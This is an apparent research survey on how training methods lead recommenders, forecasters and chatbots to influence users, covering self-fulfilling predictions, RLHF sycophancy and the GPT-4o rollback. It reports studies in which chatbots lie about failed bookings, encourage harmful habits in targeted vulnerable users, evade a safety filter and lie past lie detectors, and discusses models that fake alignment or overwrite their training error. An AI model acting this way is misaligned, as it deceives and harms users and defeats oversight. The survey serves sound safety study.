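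How much a log covers depends on the system that produced it. In *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a logging policy that chose a particular action half the time covered the widest range of user states, while one that chose it 90% of the time covered a much narrower range.

Bai and colleagues varied the logs while keeping the reward fixed. Their simulated user has ten states, and at each step the recommender offers ten of 50 items. The user picks one, and this choice affects their next state. The recommender earns a reward of 1 after each step if the session continues. One logging policy offered items at random, another offered the ten best for the user's state, and a third mixed the best items with moderately good ones. The logs ranged in size from 200 to 10,000 sequences.

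The choice of log affected what the methods learned. A plain policy-gradient learner collected little reward after training on random logs, probably because they contained too few examples of what follows a good item. The researchers' method earned the most reward in every condition except the one with 10,000 random sequences, where a model of user behaviour earned more. Random logging spreads its examples over 500 combinations of state and item, so a small random log has too little data about each combination.

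Bai and colleagues let the system alternate between collecting data and training on it. As the system identified good items, it showed them more often, which left fewer chances to explore the rest. A mature recommender's logs may therefore cover a narrower range of items than a new one's.

Bai and colleagues measured how well each method ranked items and how much reward it collected, but not its influence on users. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have varied the coverage of a recommender's logs while keeping the reward fixed, then measured influence. Bai and colleagues' simulation would suit such a study, since its items already move users between states and some states may be more profitable than others. Researchers would only need to count how often each trained policy leads users into the profitable states.

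### Learning influence from fragments

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner can discover a manipulative strategy even if nobody in its data ever used one. They studied this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Their training data came from 25 recorded games between humans.

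In one task, the team earned double if the human partner delivered the soup. The trained agent learned to put a plate on the counter near the partner, who then dropped an onion and plated the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that this strategy appeared nowhere in the recordings. But some players had put plates on counters, and others had picked up nearby plates. Offline reinforcement learning could combine these two behaviors because its value estimates carry the reward for a delivery back to any action that leads to a nearby plate.

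The agent scored higher with real human partners than two agents that imitated the recordings, one of which copied only the ten best games. This is evidence that the learning method matters when the data are the same. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule, because the objectives also differed. Plain imitation ignores reward, and the selective version uses it only to choose which games to copy.

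Hong and colleagues also trained an agent that estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves. The agent blocked the way to the onions until its partner switched to tomatoes, which were worth more, and then went back to its own work. It did better than the other agents with human partners, but only about as well with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, so its advantage with humans probably came from influencing them.

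This influence was mostly benign, since it raised a score both players shared, and a kitchen game is much simpler than a news feed. Still, the plate example suggests that incomplete logs offer less protection than a company might expect. To keep a learner from finding a five-step strategy, the logs may have to lack at least one of its steps, not only the full sequence.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

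The platform that Luo and colleagues studied ran a campaign in spring 2022 to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and raised the videos' ranking scores for that group between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost stopped for each user after one reminder. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups.

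The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. For the users whom the boost reached, Luo and colleagues estimate increases of 93% in late-night use and 13.5% in total use. Total use stayed roughly 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

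Luo and colleagues explain this as "forced exploration". In their account, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it rarely showed it to them and had too little data to correct the mistake. The boost produced new responses from these users. The recommender used them to update its estimates of their preferences, and it kept using the new estimates after the boost ended.

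The changes in the feed give this account some support. Over the next eight weeks, the share of games in recommendations was 3.9% higher for the treatment group than for the control group, and the share of books was 2.4% lower, both in relative terms. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign generally gained more. Users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended, but that increase did not follow the same pattern. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking system doesn't control, did not change.

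But Luo and colleagues infer the recommender's update from its effects, and they can't fully rule out that the reminders strengthened users' attachment to the platform. The feed might also have changed partly because people were using the app later at night, if the late-night feed contains more games. Their theory predicts the largest response among users who previously saw a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A stronger test would keep the reminder responses out of the recommender's training data for a random half of the treated users. If use still rose for weeks in that half, the users must have changed.

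If the explanation is right, one extra video among the 3,200 or so that a typical user sees in eight days was enough to change the feed for weeks. Missing data would then be fragile protection, since a marketing campaign or even a safety message could supply it. In this case, though, the recommender needed to learn about only one step, and users responded to it immediately. A five-step sequence with a delayed reward would be much harder to reveal by accident.

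People at the platform chose the boost, and according to Luo and colleagues, the algorithm discovered preferences that users already had. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a recommender learned to manipulate anyone. The study did not compare learning algorithms or measure users' welfare, although some people probably slept less because of the extra use between 1 and 5 a.m.

### Exploration in a communication game

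Exploration can also change which policy a learner settles on even when the learner has plenty of data about every action. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies this in a game between a Q-learning algorithm that gives advice (the sender) and a person who acts on it (the receiver). The sender sees a number x between 0 and 1, such as the best price for a holiday flat, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action y. The receiver's payoff is −(y − x)² and the sender's is −(y − x − b)², so a positive b means the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does.

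The receiver knows the sender's current policy, including how often it explores, and chooses the best action given the message. In the main model, the sender's discount factor is 0, but the sender can still learn to influence the receiver because the payoff arrives in the same round.

When b is 0, both sides would do best if every message revealed x exactly, but exploration interferes with this. Suppose the sender reports x truthfully 90% of the time and otherwise picks a message at random. The receiver allows for the random messages by moving every action towards the average of 0.5. With 21 possible values of x, the message for 0.10 leads to an action of 0.14, while the message for 0.05 leads to 0.095. When x is 0.10, the sender therefore does better to exaggerate and report 0.05. The receiver then becomes more cautious, and the sender ends up using the same message for several values near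 0 or near 1.

The sender started from an uninformative policy in 1,000 simulations and from a fully truthful one in another 1,000. It never settled on the fully revealing policy, although it always achieved at least 98% of the possible benefit. When the randomness in its choices instead faded very slowly, it nearly always found that policy.

Calvano and colleagues prove that the sender's policy never settles if b is large enough to matter. In their simulations, the sender kept inflating its messages in a repeating cycle, yet both sides did better than in the best equilibrium of the standard theory, which assumes a fully rational sender. Making exploration fade more slowly eventually lowered the sender's payoff, though it had helped when the two sides wanted the same thing. The exploration schedule therefore affected the policy even though the payoff function stayed the same, which supports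 the modest version of the claim about learning algorithms.

These results concern how much information the sender conveys to the receiver, not manipulation. The sender influences the receiver's actions, but the receiver understands how the sender behaves, keeps the same preferences and benefits from listening. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who adapted more slowly than the algorithm would get less information, and that the sender's policy might become increasingly extreme. That would be closer to manipulation, but they leave it to future work.

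## Whether learners trained to predict come to steer what they predict

Companies train many systems only to make predictions, such as which video a user will click on or which word comes next in a text. But people act on predictions, so a system could lower its error by making the world easier to predict. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story about this, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, in which a machine answers questions about the future and learns from how its answers turn out.

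The characters in Demski's story disagree about what the machine will learn. An intern points out that several forecasts might each come true if the machine announced them, so it would have to choose between them somehow. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's answers towards what has already happened, which is different from searching for the answers that score best. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by making the world less predictable to everyone else. Demski said afterwards that he was very uncertain about all of this and didn't stand behind any one character's view.

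### Credit for one effect of an answer

Demski developed the mathematician's point in the essay *Partial Agency* (2019). He calls a system a partial agent if it optimises through some effects of its outputs and ignores others. We normally want a forecaster to lower its error by matching its predictions to events, not by changing events.

Suppose a neural network can answer question 1 slightly worse in a way that makes question 2 much easier. In supervised learning, the update after question 1 weakens the parts of the network that produced the worse answer. The update after question 2 strengthens the parts that answered question 2 well, whether or not they had made it easy. The manipulative part is therefore strengthened only if it also helped answer question 2. Even then, Demski argues, other parts of the network, which he calls parasites, can answer the easy question just as well and share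 in the strengthening.

Reinforcement learning with a discount factor above 0 is different, because it can credit the worse first answer with the easier question that followed.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, suggested in the discussion of *Partial Agency* that the difference comes from what each algorithm treats as a separate data point. A supervised learner treats each question and its answer as one data point, so it can't represent the effect of one answer on the next question. A reinforcement learner treats a whole episode as one data point, so it takes into account influence within an episode but not on later episodes. Demski first accepted this explanation but then rejected it, because he found a method that doesn't assume separate data points and still doesn't reward manipulation.

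### The Solomonoff induction argument

That method is Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of predicting that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. Each hypothesis starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit in its program. After each observation, the method multiplies each weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to what happened. The forecast is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. No computer can run it, but it is a good test case because it includes every manipulative hypothesis.

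Suppose the hypothesis with the most weight manipulates people by giving some less accurate forecasts that make later events easier to predict. Because this hypothesis dominates the average, people hear those forecasts and react to them. A rival hypothesis forecasts the earlier events as accurately as it can and then predicts the later, easier events equally well. Both hypotheses get the same credit for the later events, but the manipulative one gets less for the earlier ones.

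In an invented example, the manipulator gives a probability of 0.4 to the first event that happens in each round, the rival gives it 0.5, and both give 0.9 to the second event. The rival's weight therefore grows by a factor of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 per round relative to the manipulator's. If the rival's program is 10 bits longer, it starts with 1/1,024 of the manipulator's weight and overtakes it in round 32. The manipulator's share of the average keeps falling until it is too small to change what people do.

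This works because Solomonoff induction scores each hypothesis on what it would have predicted, regardless of which one determined the announced forecast. A reinforcement learner must track the action it took, so the consequences of that action count towards the action's value.

By the same arithmetic, the rival needs 344 rounds if the manipulator gives 0.49 to the first event instead of 0.4. If manipulation doesn't reduce accuracy at all, the rival never catches up and the argument fails. Demski accepts that manipulators might be common in practice even if they lose in the limit. He describes the essay as very rough intuitions and lists a formal version of the argument for supervised learning as an open question.

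### Who gets the benefit

A commenter on *Partial Agency* objected that evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best-scoring models, should favour far-sighted ones, because a parameter that made later questions easier would improve later scores and so survive. In a follow-up discussion, Demski replied that when a whole population answers the same stream of questions, every member benefits from the easier ones, including members that did nothing to make them easier. The commenter withdrew the argument.

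Demski's reply is right for a shared stream, but evolutionary search doesn't always use one. In the experiments with population-based training, each learner had its own copy of the environment and kept any gain from changing that copy, unless context swapping passed the gain to another learner. The effect of selection therefore depends mainly on whether a model that changes the data benefits more than its competitors do. Scoring 20 candidate recommenders on the same logs is close to Demski's case. An A/B test is closer to population-based training, since each version keeps its own users.

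*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses a similar idea as a safeguard by having forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. If one forecaster makes an event more certain, its rival can also predict that event more easily, so neither gains an advantage.

### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that somehow brings about its own truth. Such a prediction need not be any less accurate, so Demski's argument about parasites doesn't rule it out.

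Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. If the AI announces a probability p, the real probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast p is honest if it is still correct after readers react to it, meaning f(p) = p. These "fixed points" are 10%, 60% and 90%.

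Suppose the AI's score is its squared error. On average this is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect forecaster, and it is smallest when a run is almost certain or almost impossible. The average error is 0.09 at the honest forecasts of 10% and 90%, and 0.24 at 60%. But an AI that searched every possible forecast for the lowest error would exaggerate the risk by announcing that a run was certain. The announcement would make the real probability 94.6%, and the AI would have lowered its average error to 0.054 by bringing down the bank.

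An AI that learns by gradient descent, adjusting p in small steps, need not do this. The slope of the average error has two parts:

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

The first part moves the forecast towards the current probability of a run. The second accounts for the forecast's effect on that probability. Researchers call leaving out the second part a "stop-gradient". Ordinary supervised training leaves it out without anyone planning it, because the data record whether a run happened but not how a different forecast would have changed the probability.

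With a stop-gradient and small steps, an AI that starts by forecasting 50% ends up at 10%, and one that starts at 70% ends up at 90%. The starting point decides the outcome, and the learner never compares the two results to see which is easier to predict. Repeatedly retraining the AI on the latest outcomes leads to the same two forecasts. According to *Performative Prediction* (2024), a UAI conference tutorial, retraining converges to a single stable point if the data don't respond too strongly to the model. For squared error in the bank example, this means a one-point change in the forecast must move the real probability by less than one point. The example breaks this condition around 60%, which allows two stable outcomes.

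How the AI arrived at 90% matters for predicting what a more capable system would do, even if it might not matter to the bank's customers. If 90% resulted from the starting point, a better learner of the same kind would have no incentive to look for a more predictable disaster. An AI that chose its forecasts for their effects would find more such disasters as it improved.

Demski discussed the boundary between these cases in the comments on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019). He imagined a person who often asks the machine what they will do and then tends to do it. The first forecasts reflect the person's habits. Following them makes the person's behavior more regular, which makes the next forecasts more accurate, and so on. The machine and the person together converge on a self-fulfilling forecast, although no part of the algorithm searches for one. If the machine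 learns to anticipate this process, some of the convergence happens inside its own computation.

Lukas Finnveden argued in the same discussion that when forecasts affect the data, training would favour any model that happened to find fixed points, meaning forecasts that stay accurate once announced, because its predictions would score well. His argument seems right, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model would learn to forecast 90% rather than 10% when either forecast would hold.

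### Results on scoring rules

A scoring rule is "proper" if reporting its true beliefs gives a forecaster the best score it can expect. Squared error and the log loss that developers use to train language models are both proper. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on these rules assumes forecasts can't affect outcomes, and traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

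Without that assumption, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where the best-scoring forecast is dishonest, even though exactly one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild conditions, an honest forecast that isn't completely certain almost never gets the best score. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a specially designed rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small. But such rules are impractical because the penalty for the same mistake must vary enormously across probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the dishonesty arbitrarily small.

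They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, which is large for a forecast that is supposed to be honest. These were toy worlds with linear responses, so the figure is only a rough guide. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had earlier found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

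So changing the objective helps only in limited cases, while changing the update rule does better in this theory. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures, including repeated retraining and repeated gradient descent, lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. These procedures hold the outcome fixed while they improve the forecast. This is good evidence for the stronger version of the claim about learning algorithms, because the scoring rule stays the same and more training would still bring the learner closer to an honest forecast, not to the best-scoring one.

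This does not guarantee safety. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023) warns that such a system might still optimise outcomes to find a fixed point, with bad consequences. A more cautious design is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

### When the trained model has goals

All of these arguments concern what training rewards. Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI safety, objected that supervised learning might produce a network that contains its own optimiser, a process that searches for ways to reach some goal. Suppose the goal is a low value in the computer memory that stores the training error. The network would answer a very wide range of questions well, since that keeps the error low. Once it had learned enough about the computer, it might output a string that exploited a software bug and overwrote the stored value, even though no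 earlier training update had rewarded doing so.

Evan Hubinger, who also works on internal optimisers, agreed that this was possible but said he would be very surprised to see it. He expected trained networks to acquire goals that are simple to state in terms of their inputs, much as evolution gave humans an aversion to pain rather than a wish to spread their DNA. A goal about a memory location, by contrast, requires a detailed model of the computer. Dai answered that networks with simpler goals would score worse on diverse data, so enough training might favour the complicated goal. Hubinger thought some other failure could easily come first, such as a model only pretending to share its developers' goals.

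Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, described how a network that starts with the goal of giving accurate answers could still reach Dai's result. As it learns about itself, it would learn that an accurate answer always matches the label stored in memory, and its goal might then shift from the answer to the label. Byrnes thought this could happen even after training had ended. If training continued, errors in the labels would make the shift more likely, because the stored label would predict the score better than the truth would.

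Demski accepted Dai's point that training one answer at a time isn't enough to ensure that a system changes only its beliefs and not the world. He had already noted that internal optimisers weaken his argument about parasites. If one coherent structure both makes the questions easier and answers them, it receives all the credit, and other parts of the network may lack the information needed to exploit what it does. He claims only that training can produce partial agents while "the rules of the game remain intact".

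Hubinger worried more generally that a program which pursues its goal through every available effect may be simpler than one that ignores some of them. Solomonoff induction initially favours short programs, so it might start with a manipulator far ahead. Demski replied that the manipulator still loses in the limit. In the invented example, a rival whose program is 100 bits longer needs 311 rounds to overtake it. That reply works only if the manipulator keeps predicting less accurately than its rival. A model that forecasts honestly whenever its answers affect its training, and manipulates people only afterwards, loses no accuracy in training, so no number of rounds would remove it.

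Greater capability affects these arguments differently. The bank example applies to strong learners too, because a stop-gradient omits the same term however accurate the model becomes. Dai's and Byrnes's cases depend on the model's knowledge and goals, and they become easier to imagine as models learn more about computers and their own training. Plans to keep forecasts away from the training data remove any reward for self-fulfilling forecasts, but a very capable model could still work out that such forecasts exist, though it would need some reason to make them.

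John_Maxwell and Hubinger disagreed about how readily a model would recognise itself, though neither offered an experiment. John_Maxwell argued that a predictor might represent the machine called Predict-O-Matic as one more object in the world, without recognising it as itself. Hubinger thought training would favour a more compact network that used the same components to make predictions and to model Predict-O-Matic.

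### Tests on language models

Developers first train a language model to predict each next word in text that people have already written. The model's outputs cannot change that text, so training does not reward it for making later words easier to predict. When people use the model, however, its own words become part of the text it continues, so it could in principle steer towards text that is easy to predict.

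*What's the plan?* (2026) studies rhyming poetry and finds that models choose words to prepare for an upcoming rhyme. The researchers could change the rhyme by intervening on the model's internal activity. This planning is consistent with training to predict one word at a time, because human poets also choose words with the rhyme in mind, and a model has to do something similar to predict a poet's next word well.

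The same difficulty affects direct tests for steering. In the discussion of *Steering behaviour: testing for non-myopia in language models*, a critic imagined a prompt introducing a dialogue in which an AI never says anything offensive. An accurate predictor would avoid openings likely to lead to an insult, since they would be rare in such a dialogue. It would appear to look ahead even though it was only predicting the next word. The reply conceded that a test with this prompt would provide little evidence about whether the model is myopic.

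*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* proposes giving language models the unit tests that Krueger and colleagues designed for simpler learners. A commenter doubted that anyone could distinguish a model that cares about later rounds from one imitating a character who does. Another suggestion was to use tasks very different from the training text, perhaps in an invented language.

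A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same forecasting task with the same scoring rule. The first copy would learn from simulated people who react to its forecasts. The second would learn from parallel simulations where nobody saw its forecasts. Researchers would then let people see both copies' forecasts and check whether the first made their behaviour more predictable than the second did. Running the experiment once with supervised updates and once with reinforcement learning would test Demski's claim about the update rule.

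## Language models trained on user feedback

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's reactions to its replies. From then on, its own outputs shape the data it learns from. Training a chatbot on its users' ratings is much like training a news feed on clicks.

### How reactions become a training signal

A company can collect reactions as ratings, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply, or as comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two replies. Developers often use comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives every reply a score r. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

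1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so a reply that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores fit the choices people made, then train the language model to write replies that score well. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a common form of RLHF in which the model writes only the next reply in a conversation and learns from feedback on that reply. The horizon is one step, so the model gets no credit for what the user does later. But people read a reply before they rate it, so a reply can raise its own score by swaying their judgement. Suppose a chatbot tries to book a flight and fails. If it admits this, the disappointed user gives a thumbs-down. If it claims that the flight is booked, the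 user gives a thumbs-up and only learns the truth later. Even a learner with γ = 0 gives the lie full credit, just as it would credit the first conspiracy video if Bob scored it after it had changed his views.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training on a reward model changes a chatbot's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the best policy is

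new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where β sets how hard the training pushes towards reward. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the original model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and that agreeing scores one point more than correcting. Training then raises the rate of agreement to 40% at β = 1 and to 93% at β = 4. If correcting scores one point more, the same training makes agreement rarer.

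Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

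### A chatbot trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot directly on users' ratings to see whether it would learn to manipulate them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. There were four settings:

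| Setting | Chatbot replies | What users rate highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | 2 | Not hearing that the booking failed | To lie about it, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | 2 | Later replies, if they took a risk and enjoyed it | To play down the risk |
| Politics | 1 | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

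Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot with repeated rounds of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples without comparing them. In each round, the latest version of the chatbot held new conversations. The researchers took the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then updated the chatbot to make replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.

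The chatbot's replies were almost all unproblematic at the start, except for some in the advice setting, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit mentioned selling medication from her workplace to raise money, and the trained chatbot praised the plan. Each therapy and politics conversation contained only one chatbot reply, so the chatbot learned to manipulate these users without any reward from later steps.

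In the advice setting, the user acts on the chatbot's first reply, and a good experience raises the rating of the second. Williams and colleagues selected conversations by their average rating, so the first reply also got credit for that increase. If each reply were credited only with its own rating, the chatbot would be rewarded less for nudging people towards the risk. Training a chatbot this way on the same simulated users would show how much of the nudging came from crediting replies with later ratings.

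Some people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction don't want it to encourage their habit, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded encouragement, and others who didn't. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

At first, the chatbot could use background notes that described gameable users as gullible and the others as independent. When the notes differed only in the users' favourite colour, it still learned to target the gameable users, who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. When the two groups began with identical information, the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

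Williams and colleagues tried two main ways to prevent this. They mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, which improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it mostly changed the form of the manipulation. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to raise doubts about the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch. Users still disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot could earn a high rating by avoiding the subject in any way the filter missed.

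Ordinary tests would probably have missed much of this. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were gameable, the difference disappeared. When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply, so it is weak evidence about intent.

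Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the settings are artificial. The booking tool always fails, risky choices in the advice setting turn out well, and no real people took part. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but it does not show how many real users would do so.

### Behaviour the model already has

The learners in the toy experiments started untrained and had to discover how to exert influence by trial and error. A pretrained language model has been trained on text containing a great deal of flattery, excuses and bad advice, and can produce all of them. It may also be able to detect signs that someone is easily influenced. Feedback then only has to make some of this behaviour more common.

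That can happen quickly with Williams and colleagues' method. Each round used one conversation for each of 160 opening situations per environment, and kept ten conversations as good examples. If 5% of the conversations, or eight, happened to encourage a harmful habit, and users rated those highest, eight of the ten good examples would encourage it. The next version of the chatbot would then encourage people more often, supplying more examples for the following round. As with the five-step sequence, the pretrained starting point makes the behaviour common enough to learn from.

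The formula for RLHF implies the same thing, because it multiplies the old probability of each reply, so a reply with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Shapira and colleagues show that how much training changes the model's behavior also depends on how evenly the original model's replies are split between agreeing and disagreeing with a false belief. If the original model almost never agrees, moderate training barely changes that.

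Language models can also be sycophantic before anyone trains them on approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. After pretraining, the models gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user in 59 to 78% of cases, and sided with the user's stated opinion about 72% of the time. Some of this may reflect limited knowledge more than flattery, since a model with a poor grasp of the facts is easier to talk out of a correct answer.

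The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. By the end of it, each model's sycophancy score on all three tests was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose more in the final stage, from 82% to 94%, although that stage rewarded verifiable answers rather than approval.

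*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that a model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a fixed set of preferences. The two papers must be measuring different things, because Yang and colleagues' scores were all above 50% before preference training and could not have doubled. The DPO study also trained 15 models with the same method, using preferred and rejected replies from different pairs of "teacher" models. The more sycophantic the preferred replies' teacher was relative to the rejected replies' teacher, the more sycophantic the new model became. The choice of data therefore made a large difference even with the learning method fixed.

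If a language model manipulates people after training, that is therefore weak evidence that the training revealed an incentive to do so. The model may have manipulated people from the start, or learned to do it from examples. Williams and colleagues' experiment avoids much of this problem by comparing each chatbot before and after training. The booking lies and targeted encouragement mostly appeared only after training.

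### The same feedback with different learners

Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to emerge whatever the training method, because they consider imperfect feedback its root cause. In early tests, they used a form of expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model only on its best-rated conversations. The results were similar to KTO's, but training was slower and less reliable. This supports their view only weakly, because both methods train on the model's own conversations, selected by the same ratings. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result doesn't show that a longer horizon is harmless.

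The clearest comparison of learning algorithms concerns lying. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained language models with two algorithms, DPO and GRPO, on the same labelled pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. The labels usually favoured the lie if an automated lie detector had missed it, and the truth if the detector had caught the lie. GRPO, an on-policy method, fits a reward model to the labels, has the language model write several new replies to each question, and shifts the language model towards the replies that score best. When the detector missed more than about 30% of lies, GRPO could produce models that lied in over 85% of their replies. With DPO, the figure stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

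Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference purely to the algorithms, since both had access to the same information. GRPO tries out replies to find ones that score well, while DPO learns from only one fixed pair of replies per question. This is good evidence for the modest version of the claim about learning algorithms, but it doesn't establish the stronger one. Basic DPO is derived from the same formula for the best policy as RLHF, so the two should reach the same result with unlimited data covering every possible reply. DPO's lower rate of lying may come from limited exploration, which more varied data could change. The penalty for moving away from the original model also mattered, since a strong enough penalty brought GRPO's rate of lying close to zero with a detector that caught about 70% of lies.

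In this experiment, a lie was a statement that contradicted information in the conversation. A formula chose the preferred reply, so no real or simulated person had to believe the lies. A learner that learns to tell lies that a formula rewards might also learn to win over a person, but the experiment didn't test that.

A reward model can also change a chatbot's behaviour without further training. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n replies and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. Shapira and colleagues found that a larger n made agreement with mistaken users more common on questions where the reward model favoured it, and less common on the others. A version trained with PPO also agreed with mistaken users more often than the model it started from. They measured the PPO version only on all the questions together, so the figures don't show whether PPO or best-of-n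 has the larger effect.

Increasing the amount of selection can reverse its effect. In an invented example, a model corrects a mistaken user 80% of the time, for a score of 1. It agrees clumsily 18% of the time, for a score of 0, and very charmingly the other 2%, for a score of 3. With n = 4, the user sees an agreeing reply about 8% of the time, down from 20% without selection, because the four replies usually include a correction, which outscores clumsy agreement. With n = 64, the figure is about 73%, because the replies usually include a charming one. A company that tested only n = 4 would conclude that its reward model encouraged honesty. Shapira and colleagues show that the same reversal can occur in RLHF as β rises.

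Several other comparisons are less direct. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that training continuously on newly generated replies is more vulnerable to reward hacking than refreshing the replies in a few separate rounds. This is consistent with Cundy and Gleave's result, but it concerns flaws in the reward generally. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained two models to compete for audiences in tasks such as sales, elections and social media. It used both rejection fine-tuning, which trains on successful replies, and a method that adds written feedback. Harmful behaviour, such as misrepresenting a product, increased in nine of ten cases. Both methods therefore produced harm, but the second also used more information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the learning algorithm.

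*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* varies the training horizon by comparing single-turn with multi-turn reinforcement learning, using the same judges, scoring rubric and algorithm. Multi-turn training reliably matched or beat single-turn training only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like. However, the comparison measures how well the assistants performed, not whether they influenced users to get better scores. The two methods also differed in the source of their conversations, since single-turn training started from real ones.

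We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that isolates the learning algorithm's effect on whether a chatbot manipulates users. Williams and colleagues' simulated users would be a good way to test this. Researchers could keep the users and the way they rate replies the same, then train one chatbot on its own new conversations and another on a fixed log. They could also train two chatbots that differ only in whether a reply gets credit for ratings later in the conversation.

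### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on 25 April. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

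According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the problem, because it can favour agreeable replies.

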